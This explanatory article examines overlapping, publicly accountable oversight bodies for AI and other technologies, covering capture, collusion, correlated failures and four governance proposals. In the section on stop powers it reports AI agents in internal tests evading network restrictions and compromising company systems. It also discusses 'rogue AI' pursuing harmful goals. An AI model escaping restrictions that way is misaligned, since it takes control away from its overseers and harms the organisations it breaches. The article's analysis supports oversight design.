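# Democratically governed, overlapping oversight bodies for powerful technologies

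## What an overlapping, democratically governed oversight body is

An oversight body is an organisation whose job is to find out whether others are following rules or creating danger, and to report or act on what it finds. The Roman poet Juvenal asked in a satire who will guard the guards themselves, and the same question applies to any oversight body. Madison addressed the same problem in government in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. He wrote that a government must be able to control the governed, and that its designers must then "oblige it to controul itself".

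One way to oversee a dangerous technology is to have several public bodies watch it and one another, all answering to the public. The proposal has four parts. Independence means the people being overseen do not appoint, pay or direct the overseer. Accountability to the public means citizens, directly or through elected representatives, can learn what the overseer has done and change its leadership or mandate. Redundancy means more than one body can do the same task, so oversight can continue if one fails. Mutual monitoring means the bodies check each other's work as well as the technology.

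Each part can exist without the rest. US Supreme Court justices are independent because they hold office for life, but voters cannot remove them and no second court repeats their work. Members of the Senate's ethics committee answer to voters but are not independent of the fellow senators they judge. Redundancy alone is easiest to see in a machine. The Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems, which *The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) held up as an example to managers of public agencies. American accounting firms that audit private companies monitor each other by reviewing each other's work under their profession's own scheme. Yet each firm takes its fee from the company it audits, answers to no electorate, and is usually that company's only auditor.

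Some existing institutions already do parts of this oversight. An audit agency examines how public money is spent and how well public programmes perform, and usually reports to the legislature. A court decides disputes that others bring to it, and its rulings bind the parties. An inspectorate enters sites or systems to examine conduct directly, often without waiting for a complaint.

Independence and accountability are in tension. An overseer whom nobody can dismiss may ignore the public, while one whom a minister can dismiss at will may stop finding things that embarrass the minister. Madison wanted the departments of government to be as independent of one another as possible while all drawing their authority from the people, ideally "through channels, having no communication whatever with one another". He also thought that if the legislature controlled judges' salaries, their independence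 in every other respect would be "merely nominal". He allowed an exception to popular selection for judges because their work demands special qualifications, and anyone staffing a body that has to understand advanced software will want the same exception.

In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel lecture in economics, Hurwicz (2007) considered how to oversee guards without an endless chain of further guards. Voters can end the chain by removing supervisors who tolerate corruption below them. Alternatively, three guards can monitor each other in a circle. The first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz noted that the circle works only if monitoring actually produces honest behaviour. That is a strong assumption, since the guards could agree to steal the treasure together. Voters have little reason to join the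 theft because the treasure is theirs, but they see very little of what the guards do. Having the guards report their findings to voters partly addresses both problems, and this is the basic case for combining mutual monitoring with public accountability. The argument is about incentives, and Hurwicz supported it with what the lecture called "casual empiricism", meaning everyday observation without statistics.

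### An invented example

In a hypothetical arrangement, three public bodies, A, B and C, examine the same companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Each has its own staff and budget. Each also re-examines, from the beginning, a sample of the cases on which the other two have already reported, which is known as a back-check. A parliamentary committee and a panel of ordinary citizens receive all three bodies' reports.

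Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that can break into computer networks unaided, then releases one that can. If A examines the model and reports no violation, that is a miss. If the model lacks the ability but A reports that it has it, that is a false alarm. A designer has to consider both errors because adding a second and third body tends to reduce misses but also adds false alarms, at least where one body's alarm is enough to trigger action. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that redundancy makes public administration more reliable. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended that theory to cover both kinds of error, which statisticians call type I and type II.

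Now suppose that A, B and C all pass the model because they used the same faulty test, which the developer supplied. This is a common-cause failure, in which several bodies fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same data, training or funder. The term comes from engineering. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* explains that such failures can make a standard reliability calculation dangerously underestimate risk.

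The best-known cases come from aviation and rocketry. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The aircraft could fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry considered the loss of all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged every engine, and they restarted only after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, a guidance computer shut down because it could not handle a number that was too large, and control passed to its backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

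The risk that a redundant system will fail is usually calculated by multiplying the small probabilities that each part fails, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. Three oversight bodies that use the same test can all fail for the same reason, as the Ariane computers did, even if their offices are separate. Another risk, illustrated by the instrument-fault rule, is that people who trust a redundant system may disbelieve evidence that all of it has failed.

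A shared weakness can also go unnoticed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants includes components that would have failed if they had been needed, as well as those that did fail. Downer describes a backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that was used so rarely it could break without anyone noticing. An oversight body that has gone years without a serious case may also have stopped working without anyone noticing, and back-checks are one way to find out.

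Capture and collusion differ from other failures because somebody benefits from them. Capture occurs when an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees, or whoever controls its budget and appointments. Body A might refuse every gift from the AI companies and still, in practice, serve the minister who sets its budget, which is the dependence that worried Madison.

Collusion is an open or tacit agreement, between an overseer and the overseen or among overseers, to hide what was found. Hurwicz gives the example of an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs, so each added layer of supervision meant another person to pay. The scheme ended when judicial officials from outside the agency set up a sting, which also advanced their careers. In the three-body example, B could go easy on A's cases in its back-checks, and A could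 do the same for B, without the two ever discussing it.

### Duplication, overlap and chains of approval

Two oversight bodies overlap if they have different tasks but oversee some of the same things, as when a privacy regulator and a banking regulator both examine the software a bank uses to decide on loans. If they do the same task, they duplicate each other. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that reports to Congress, draws a similar line. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), agencies overlap if they have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and duplicate each other if they carry on the same activities or provide the same services to the same people.

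GAO studies overlap mostly in order to remove it. A 2010 law requires the office to report every year on duplicative federal programmes, and its reports from 2011 to 2014 listed 188 areas where the government could cut or better manage overlap, save money or raise revenue. Its report for 2025 made 148 new recommendations, according to National Taxpayers Union's *New legislation would help stop program duplication before it starts*. Still, GAO accepts that involving several agencies may be "appropriate or beneficial" where the work is large or complex.

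Landau went much further, claiming that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on a defence procurement blog. Landau and Chisholm later added that an organisation without spare parts becomes "error-intolerant", so that one failure can endanger the whole. The point about detection matters more for an oversight body, because nobody may tell an inspectorate that it has missed a violation. Its report would be the same as for a clean site, whereas a ministry that fails to pay pensions will hear from pensioners.

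Not every existing overlap is a safeguard. More than a dozen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, according to a GAO count cited in Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011). Doran argues that this kind of redundancy arises "by accident rather than by design", because congressional committees have overlapping jurisdictions and strong reasons to protect and extend them. If that is right, the number of agencies in a field is poor evidence that anyone arranged them to catch each other's mistakes.

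The differences in how the bodies work matter more. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sort redundant military units partly by whether they are identical or differentiated. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which a general said were as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore treat the pair as a case of services expanding their own programmes. They contrast it, in effect, with American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, which used very different technology but could each inflict massive damage on the Soviet Union. (They call this second case "mission overlap", although the three forces have one task and so count as duplication in the sense above.) Three AI oversight bodies would do better to resemble the bombers, submarines and missiles, by examining the same question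 with different tests, staff and ways of obtaining evidence.

In a chain of approvals, every body must consent before anything goes ahead. People often confuse this with redundancy because both involve many bodies. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the arithmetic for such a chain: if each of 100 steps works 99% of the time and all must work, the whole succeeds 36.6% of the time. In the three-body example, no body needs another's consent. A can report a violation even if B and C have found nothing, and B's silence does not clear the developer.

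A chain catches some dangers because one alert member can stop a bad project by refusing it. But it also stops good projects, and it gives each member a veto to bargain with. Madison distrusted an absolute veto for the executive because its holder might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. Long chains can also make their members careless. *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a Law & Liberty essay by a former head of a university department, describes proposals that passed through several reviewers and still contained glaring errors, apparently because each reviewer assumed that somebody else would read them closely. Parallel bodies can have the same problem, since one body may skim a file that it knows the others have read.

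Parallel bodies, unlike a chain, need a way to settle disagreements. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by feeding the same data to several machines and taking the majority's answer. Majority rule would often work badly for oversight, because two bodies that missed a violation would outvote the one that found it. Some person or institution has to read the conflicting reports and judge. Downer notes the same difficulty in aircraft, where backups for the mechanism that chooses between redundant systems would need another mechanism to choose between them, and so on without end. In the example, the parliamentary committee and the citizens' panel do the judging. Because both receive every report, neither can bury a finding alone, though this doesn't guarantee that either will understand it.

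### Why a powerful technology makes the problem harder

Secrecy weakens oversight by voters first. Hurwicz's voters remove corrupt officials because they learn of the corruption. An AI developer has commercial reasons to hide how its systems work, and a body that discovers a dangerous ability may have good reasons not to publish the details. Much of what A, B and C find could then go only to people with permission to read it. If the parliamentary committee has that permission but the citizens' panel does not, one of the two routes to the public closes in the cases that matter most.

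Experts are also scarce. Three bodies that recruit from the same small pool will hire people who trained in the same places, trust the same methods, and have often worked for the companies under examination or hope to. Shared training and methods can make the bodies fail for the same reason, and ties to the companies can lead to capture. Adding more bodies makes the shortage worse.

Rapid change makes it hard to measure how often oversight fails. Engineers can estimate how often an engine fails because engines of one type fly for years. Nobody has a comparable record for oversight of a new system. By the time back-checks have shown how often A misses violations, the developers may have moved on to systems that A's tests do not fit. Landau's warning that it is "the height of folly" to program solutions prematurely applies to a statute that fixes the tests in detail, because it will give all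 three bodies the same obsolete tests.

Giving overseers access to a powerful technology also creates a risk. An auditor gains little power from seeing a ministry's accounts, but an overseer who can run an AI model capable of finding flaws in other people's software could use that capability, leak it, or hand it to a government that wants it. The concern is even stronger for a body that does its own research on advanced AI, as in the network of laboratories that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed. Redundancy increases the danger, because each additional body with full access is another place from which the model can leak. One compromise would be to let B back-check A from A's records without touching the model. That would limit the exposure, but B could find only the mistakes that those records reveal.

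## Proposals for such bodies

Since 2019 several writers have proposed institutions with some of the four parts: independence, accountability to the public, redundancy and mutual monitoring. They disagree about where the danger comes from, and so about whom to watch. One proposal describes a system for watching every person on Earth. Another would put a supervisor inside each AI company, with the power to stop its work.

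### Bostrom and worldwide surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom attributes that difficulty to luck rather than wise policy.

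Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

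Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little if one person can cause the disaster. Bostrom guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such a disaster if they could, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a disaster might require anywhere from one attacker to a great many. Deterrence fails against people who do not fear punishment. The remaining options are police who can intercept anyone preparing an attack and a global authority, since some states may have reasons to strike first with a new weapon and others may refuse to police their own citizens closely enough.

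As an illustration, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom says much less about who would control the officers. Software and human overseers would watch them closely, but he does not say who these overseers would be or whom they would answer to. In a more democratic variant, described in a footnote, the software sends an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and if at least 10 of them think it deserves investigation, the authorities receive the version that identifies the wearer. This panel would check the software's suspicions, not the officers' conduct. Its low threshold would also make misses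 rarer but false alarms more common. If each citizen independently misjudged one innocent recording in ten, more than half of the innocent recordings sent to panels would go on to the authorities.

Another safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information the task requires. Because every party must approve, the parties do not serve as backups for one another, and one corrupt or frightened party could stop the monitoring of a real attacker.

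The scheme therefore has few of the four parts. Bostrom recognises that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, "it could be game over for political progress". The argument does not require accountability either. Bostrom writes that, for the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

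Worldwide democratic consent to such surveillance is unlikely. Citizens would lose privacy immediately in return for a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that might never come in their lifetime. Nearly every state would have to join, because attackers could move to one that refused. A tyrant who took over the system could also use its cameras to stop protesters, perhaps permanently. Bostrom accepts much of this, and acknowledges that even a system governments built in advance and kept on standby would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

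Bostrom's case for surveillance is conditional. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, deliberately sets aside most of the drawbacks of surveillance, and reaches no verdict on the overall balance. The hypothesis supports surveillance only in proportion to how likely it is to be true. He adds that a well-meant system begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the paper as a call to build the Panopticon, but it is less help to someone who wants to keep such a system accountable. In a world that needed the system, nobody could safely switch it off to punish its operators.

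Other critics, such as the economist Robin Hanson, question the starting point. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policy goes wrong when people design it around unlikely extremes. He also had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with weapons, germs or hacking.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule itself produces people who want to destroy civilisation. If so, a surveillance state that became tyrannical could enlarge the group it exists to stop, which Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". The main illustration is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death, but a novel is weak evidence of how many such people there are. Even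 if the effect is real, Bostrom's reasoning implies that doubling the group would raise the risk only modestly. Ćirković also suggests mapping how technologies lead to one another, so that researchers can find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Both ideas are offered as additions to Bostrom's policies.

Bostrom's more modest suggestions more closely resemble ordinary oversight. They include tracking dangerous biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories, and checking staff backgrounds. An inspectorate could do all of this without watching the whole population.

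### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bostrom considers concentrating power, whereas Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, wants to spread it out. The *Journal of Democracy* essay is about "rogue AI", meaning a powerful system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended them. Bengio argues that regulation would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some countries will have weak rules, terrorists and criminals will ignore them, and companies or armies in a race may neglect safety. He therefore wants a "Plan B", in which researchers develop safe AI systems that can defend people against rogue ones, for instance during a cyberattack too complex for human defenders.

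Bengio proposes that laboratories in several democracies do this work. They would be nonprofit and independent of every government, although governments would provide most of the money. He rejects for-profit companies because investors would push them to expand and to keep important discoveries from competitors. To keep governments from using the technology against other countries or opponents at home, the member states would negotiate the funding together, and the rules would forbid the laboratories to pursue military or economic dominance.

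Bengio proposes a multilateral umbrella organisation that would coordinate the laboratories and set their safety and governance standards. It might pool computing resources and part of the funding. It would work with a globally representative body that sets safety rules for all countries, including nondemocratic ones. Bengio also wants a link to an institution such as the United Nations, to help keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries.

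The case for several laboratories is that they would avoid single points of failure, both political and technical. If one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then collapsed, all of humanity could be in danger. In a network, the remaining democracies would have AI of comparable power. A laboratory might also create a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose. If that laboratory were far ahead of the rest, its AI could become the dominant power on the planet. But if the laboratories had been sharing their progress, the rogue AI would face several good AIs at least as capable. Bengio also wants the laboratories to be independent, because one strong authority over all of them would be another single point of failure.

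The technical part of this argument is weaker than the political part. The laboratories can stay equally capable only by sharing what they learn, so the flaw that made one system go rogue might also be in the systems defending against it. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue diverse approaches, which would help, but the more their approaches differ, the harder it is to keep them equally capable. The argument also depends on several defenders being able to beat one attacker of similar ability. They may not be able to where attack is much easier than defence, as it could be with biological weapons.

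The laboratories Bengio proposes would mainly build defensive AI. Their staff would probably be good at recognising dangerous systems, but Bengio gives them neither the job of inspecting AI companies nor the right to enter them. He calls for "multilateral checks and balances" but does not require the laboratories to inspect one another. They could fight a rogue AI once it appeared, but might not discover beforehand that one of them was about to create it.

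Secrecy puts the most strain on public accountability. Bengio wants the laboratories to share safe and beneficial applications, such as medical ones, but to keep confidential many of their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities, because attackers could exploit both. Voters would be paying for research they mostly could not see, an arrangement Bengio compares to military research. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary of the essay, Bengio asks for "strong internationally and democratically mandated governance mechanisms". A mandate would let parliaments decide the laboratories' purpose, but parliaments would need inspectors with access to the secret work to check whether the laboratories had kept to that purpose. Bengio does not describe any such inspectors, or say in the essay who would appoint the directors or who could shut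 a laboratory down.

### Dividing the work of oversight

Bengio's umbrella organisation resembles what Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, calls a coordinator. This is one of four roles that Stix says a new AI institution could take; the others are analyser, developer and investigator. Stix then considers what these roles might look like in a future European AI agency.

Treating these as separate roles helps because a body that is good at one may hinder another. A coordinator encourages its members to learn from each other and avoid duplicating work, for example by aligning their certification schemes and testing procedures. This makes results easier to compare, but it could also remove the differences that let one body catch what another misses.

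Even a coordinator that seems neutral can have considerable power, because it may decide which members to admit and which projects to take up. Stix warns that members with more resources can dominate the common position, or hedge by joining several schemes at once. Early mistakes could last, because institutions are hard to change after governments have set them up. Stix deliberately does not rank the possible arrangements, so there is no single design here to test against the four parts.

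Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, recommends a particular design for overseeing US government agencies' own use of AI, rather than the companies that develop the technology. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The article gives the example of a system that recommends denying disability benefits. Judges and members of Congress cannot easily evaluate such a system. Caputo sees this as the latest case of an old problem, in which agencies need more expertise to deal with new technology and then become harder for outsiders to understand.

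Under Caputo's plan, each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records what an AI system does, how the agency tested it, how it has changed and which officials are responsible for it. Three layers of review would build on this record:

- **Internal audit units** would work inside each agency. Caputo considers them necessary but not sufficient, because they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review.
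- **External government auditors** would include GAO and the inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, could help set the standards.
- **A central reviewer** would concentrate on the systems with the greatest effects on people. Caputo suggests placing it in the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's executive office.

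Several bodies could therefore examine the same system, and the inspectors general could also assess whether the internal audits were adequate. This arrangement provides redundancy and some mutual monitoring, though mostly the more external bodies would check the more internal ones. Caputo does not assign anyone to re-examine GAO's audits.

Courts would provide a further check, under a rule that Caputo calls "deference to audit". If an agency had completed the required audits, including independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A person who lost a benefit could still win by using the dossier to show a specific flaw that the audits had missed. Judges could then set the decision aside, send it back to the agency or order changes to the system. If a vendor claimed trade secrecy, the court could show the material to the challenger's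 experts and restrict its wider release. Bengio's network could adopt this kind of restricted disclosure to let people with a strong reason to find faults see evidence that is too sensitive to publish.

The presumption in favour of audited systems also creates a risk, because the audits could all fail for the same reason. Courts would then favour a bad system, and the challenger would have to find what three sets of professionals had overlooked.

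Independence is also a problem because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A reviewer in the Office of Management and Budget would have answered to the president even without this ruling. Of the auditors on Caputo's list, only GAO, which reports to Congress, is clearly outside the executive branch.

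### A supervisor who can order a stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) examines the companies that build the most capable AI models. It argues that people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and must answer for failing to act. An evaluator who can only look, warn and publish does not meet this standard. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no AI company that described anyone outside it with the power to stop anything.

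They propose an independent supervisory team inside each company, with an employee's level of access and funding from elsewhere. The team could halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss that person.

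Rosenbacke and colleagues use bank supervision as their model, but they include an example that counts against it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and have someone review those decisions. This rule is useful for any oversight body, because a failure to act usually leaves no record.

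A power to stop is also useless if it is used too late. Each company would publish how long it took to build a new generation of system and how long an independent team took to check it, and would commit in advance to what the reviewers must finish before the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents in internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If people with full access took two months, an outside body that waited for formal incident reports would probably take longer.

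The plan has three stages. First, a company could, on its own, publish who holds each power, record who made each important decision, and report the two times. Next, a contract would give the outside supervisor the power to stop. The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so that no company bound itself while its rivals carried on. Legislation would come last. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it essential in the long run, because a company facing a costly stop could leave the contract or move the work to another country.

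The independent body would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms. AI companies and large investors would pay a levy into a common pool, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of it. No company or fund under judgement could hold a seat, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. These rules strongly protect against capture by the companies, but they also prevent the public from replacing members. Citizens could still read the body's judgements, accounts and admitted mistakes.

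Rosenbacke and colleagues also give this body two poorly matched jobs. Their outline describes a small panel that reads companies' written answers about who holds control and does not inspect AI models. Elsewhere in the paper, the same body administers the supervisors' funding, hears the final stage of a dispute and alone can extend an emergency stop. The outline reserves one seat for an AI safety researcher, which seems too little expertise for a decision that could halt a major company's work.

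The proposal also provides little redundancy, because each company would have only one supervisory team. Investors, governments and business customers would ask the companies the same questions, so several partly independent groups would watch one another. But most would rely on what the company and its supervisor chose to disclose, so they could share the same mistaken view.

Rosenbacke and colleagues address who checks the supervisor, admitting that there is "no last checker, only the next one". Their chain of guards ends with a body that publishes its own errors and dissolves after two years if no company or fund has taken part, whereas Hurwicz's ended with voters.

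The paper supports the design mostly by analogy. An appendix lists fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to quarantine. The paper states that these are illustrations and do not show that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### What the proposals leave open

The largest gap in the four proposals is how people would be appointed. Bostrom and Bengio do not say who would choose the people in charge, and Caputo relies largely on offices that already exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to keep the companies from choosing their own supervisors, but do not say who would choose them instead, or who would pick the first members of the independent body. Without that information, nobody can judge how independent any of these bodies would be. Mutual monitoring is also incomplete in all four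 proposals, and none has one independent body routinely check another's findings.

| Proposal | Who appoints | Who pays | What overlaps | Who checks the checkers | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: worldwide surveillance | Left empty | Left empty, apart from an estimate of the cost | Left empty | Software and human overseers, whom Bostrom does not identify | Officers can stop a suspect; independent parties could stop the system by refusing permission |
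| Bengio: network of laboratories | Left empty | Mostly governments, under a joint agreement | Several laboratories do similar research and share results | An umbrella organisation sets standards; who checks that organisation is left empty | Left empty |
| Caputo: audits of government AI | Agencies staff their internal units; the rest is left empty | Left empty, apart from a call for investment | Internal, external and central reviewers can examine the same system | Inspectors general assess internal audits; courts check that agencies followed audit procedures | Courts |
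| Rosenbacke and colleagues: supervisors in AI companies | Members of the independent body choose its chair; the rest is left empty | AI companies and large investors, through a pooled levy | Investors, governments and customers ask the same questions; no second supervisory team | The independent body hears disputes and publishes its own mistakes | The supervisor; only the independent body can extend an emergency stop |

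## Mathematical models of how extra monitors reduce errors

The mathematical argument for extra oversight bodies comes from engineering. Landau opened a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, by describing a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft, and told Landau that all planes had such safety factors. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and thought public agencies could become reliable in the same way.

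Landau relied on von Neumann's work on computers with unreliable parts. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) describes a problem in which each component gives the right output with probability 1 − ε and the opposite output with probability ε, and the designer can use as many components as necessary. Von Neumann found two ways to make a reliable machine under these conditions. Landau was especially interested in how much redundancy this requires, and in a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, he wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". Each added part divides the chance of failure again, so a few spare parts can be cheaper than one perfect part.

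The same calculation works for oversight. Suppose that bodies A, B and C each miss 10% of violations, and that one body's miss makes the others no more or less likely to miss the same violation. Out of 1,000 violations, A misses 100, B misses 10 of those, and C misses one of those 10, so all three together miss 0.1%. A single body would have to cut its misses a hundredfold to do as well. In general, if each of n independent bodies misses a proportion p of violations, the proportion that all of them miss is pⁿ.

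Acquisition Talk illustrates Landau's other argument, about detecting errors, with an example from rocketry. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and the high price became obvious only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor looked for these benefits in city transport, first in a report, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, and then in the book *Parallel Systems* (1985). In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate bus and rail agencies served some of the same places. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because they were almost completely independent, trouble at one did not disrupt the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone. In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both buses and rail. It performed better than Bendor expected,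 largely because of its conservative technical design, although its managers concentrated on finishing the railway and neglected the buses for several years.

In Bendor's third case, which was about planning, two agencies in Minneapolis–St. Paul proposed rival transit systems. The rivalry gave the state legislature time to study the choice and led to a design that nobody had in mind at the start. It also became personal, and Bendor recommended formal rules for such contests.

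Three cities are too few to establish a rule, and a stopped bus is much easier to notice than a missed violation. The Bay Area case shows independence in practice, since a bus strike and a faulty train have little to do with each other. The Washington case suggests that one cautious organisation can sometimes be a reasonable alternative to two.

### Violations that are hard for everyone to find

Independence is much harder to get when several bodies try to find the same thing. According to Doran, some legal scholars have applied the reliability argument to American poverty relief. Food stamps and the earned income tax credit both help poor families, so if one misses a family, the other may still reach it. But a family that avoids all contact with the government may get neither, and adding a third programme with similar forms would not help that family much.

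*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) mathematically models one way to make software safer for life-critical uses such as flight control. Separate programmers write several versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. The model assumes that the programmers are drawn at random from a large population. They work separately, but their versions tend to fail together because some inputs are more likely than others to expose a mistake, whoever wrote the program.

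Let t be the chance that an oversight body misses a particular violation, which is higher for violations that are better hidden. If n bodies examine the violation independently, the chance that they all miss it is tⁿ. The proportion of all violations that every body misses is the average of tⁿ across violations. The basic calculation instead averages t first and then raises the result to the power n, which underestimates this proportion unless every violation is equally hard to find.

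With two bodies, the size of the mistake has a simple formula:

average of t² = (average of t)² + variance of t

The first term on the right is the answer under independence. The variance, which measures how much t differs between violations, is the extra risk. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but they land tails together more often because the same condition affects both.

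The difference can be much larger. Suppose that nine-tenths of violations are easy and one-tenth are hard. Each body misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Its average miss rate is still 10%:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

But three bodies together now miss about 5.5%, which is 55 times as many as the basic calculation predicts:

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055

Nearly all of these are hard violations. Adding more bodies of the same kind reduces the miss rate only slowly. Ten would still miss 1.4%, and it would take 24 to reach the 0.1% that three independent bodies would achieve.

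Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in their own illustration. They considered programs that each fail on about two inputs in 10,000, with failures concentrated on a small proportion of inputs. To fail less than once in a billion inputs, a system would need five versions if their failures were independent, but under their model it would need 17. They had to invent the distribution of difficult inputs because there was little data from real programs.

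Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports an experiment in which students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases.

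Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points that form an angle of 180 degrees also lie on a straight line. Using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. The student with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

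This was one experiment on one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result applied to other programs. It is even weaker evidence about inspectors. But the students probably had fewer ways to influence each other than oversight bodies that recruit from the same small pool of experts.

Giving oversight bodies different methods is a better remedy than adding similar bodies. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that versions of a program are less likely to fail together if their programmers use diverse methods. Suppose that, in the example above, A, B and C each still miss 82% of one-tenth of violations and 2% of the rest, but each has trouble with a different tenth. A might be bad at finding falsified records, B at finding hidden computing sites, and C at finding dangerous abilities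 in a model. Together they would miss only about 0.01% of violations, which is less than if their failures were independent, because the other two bodies usually catch the violations that one tends to miss.

| Where each body's weakness lies | Missed by one body | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth of violations | 10% | 5.5% |
| No particular place (independent errors) | 10% | 0.1% |
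| A different tenth for each body | 10% | 0.01% |

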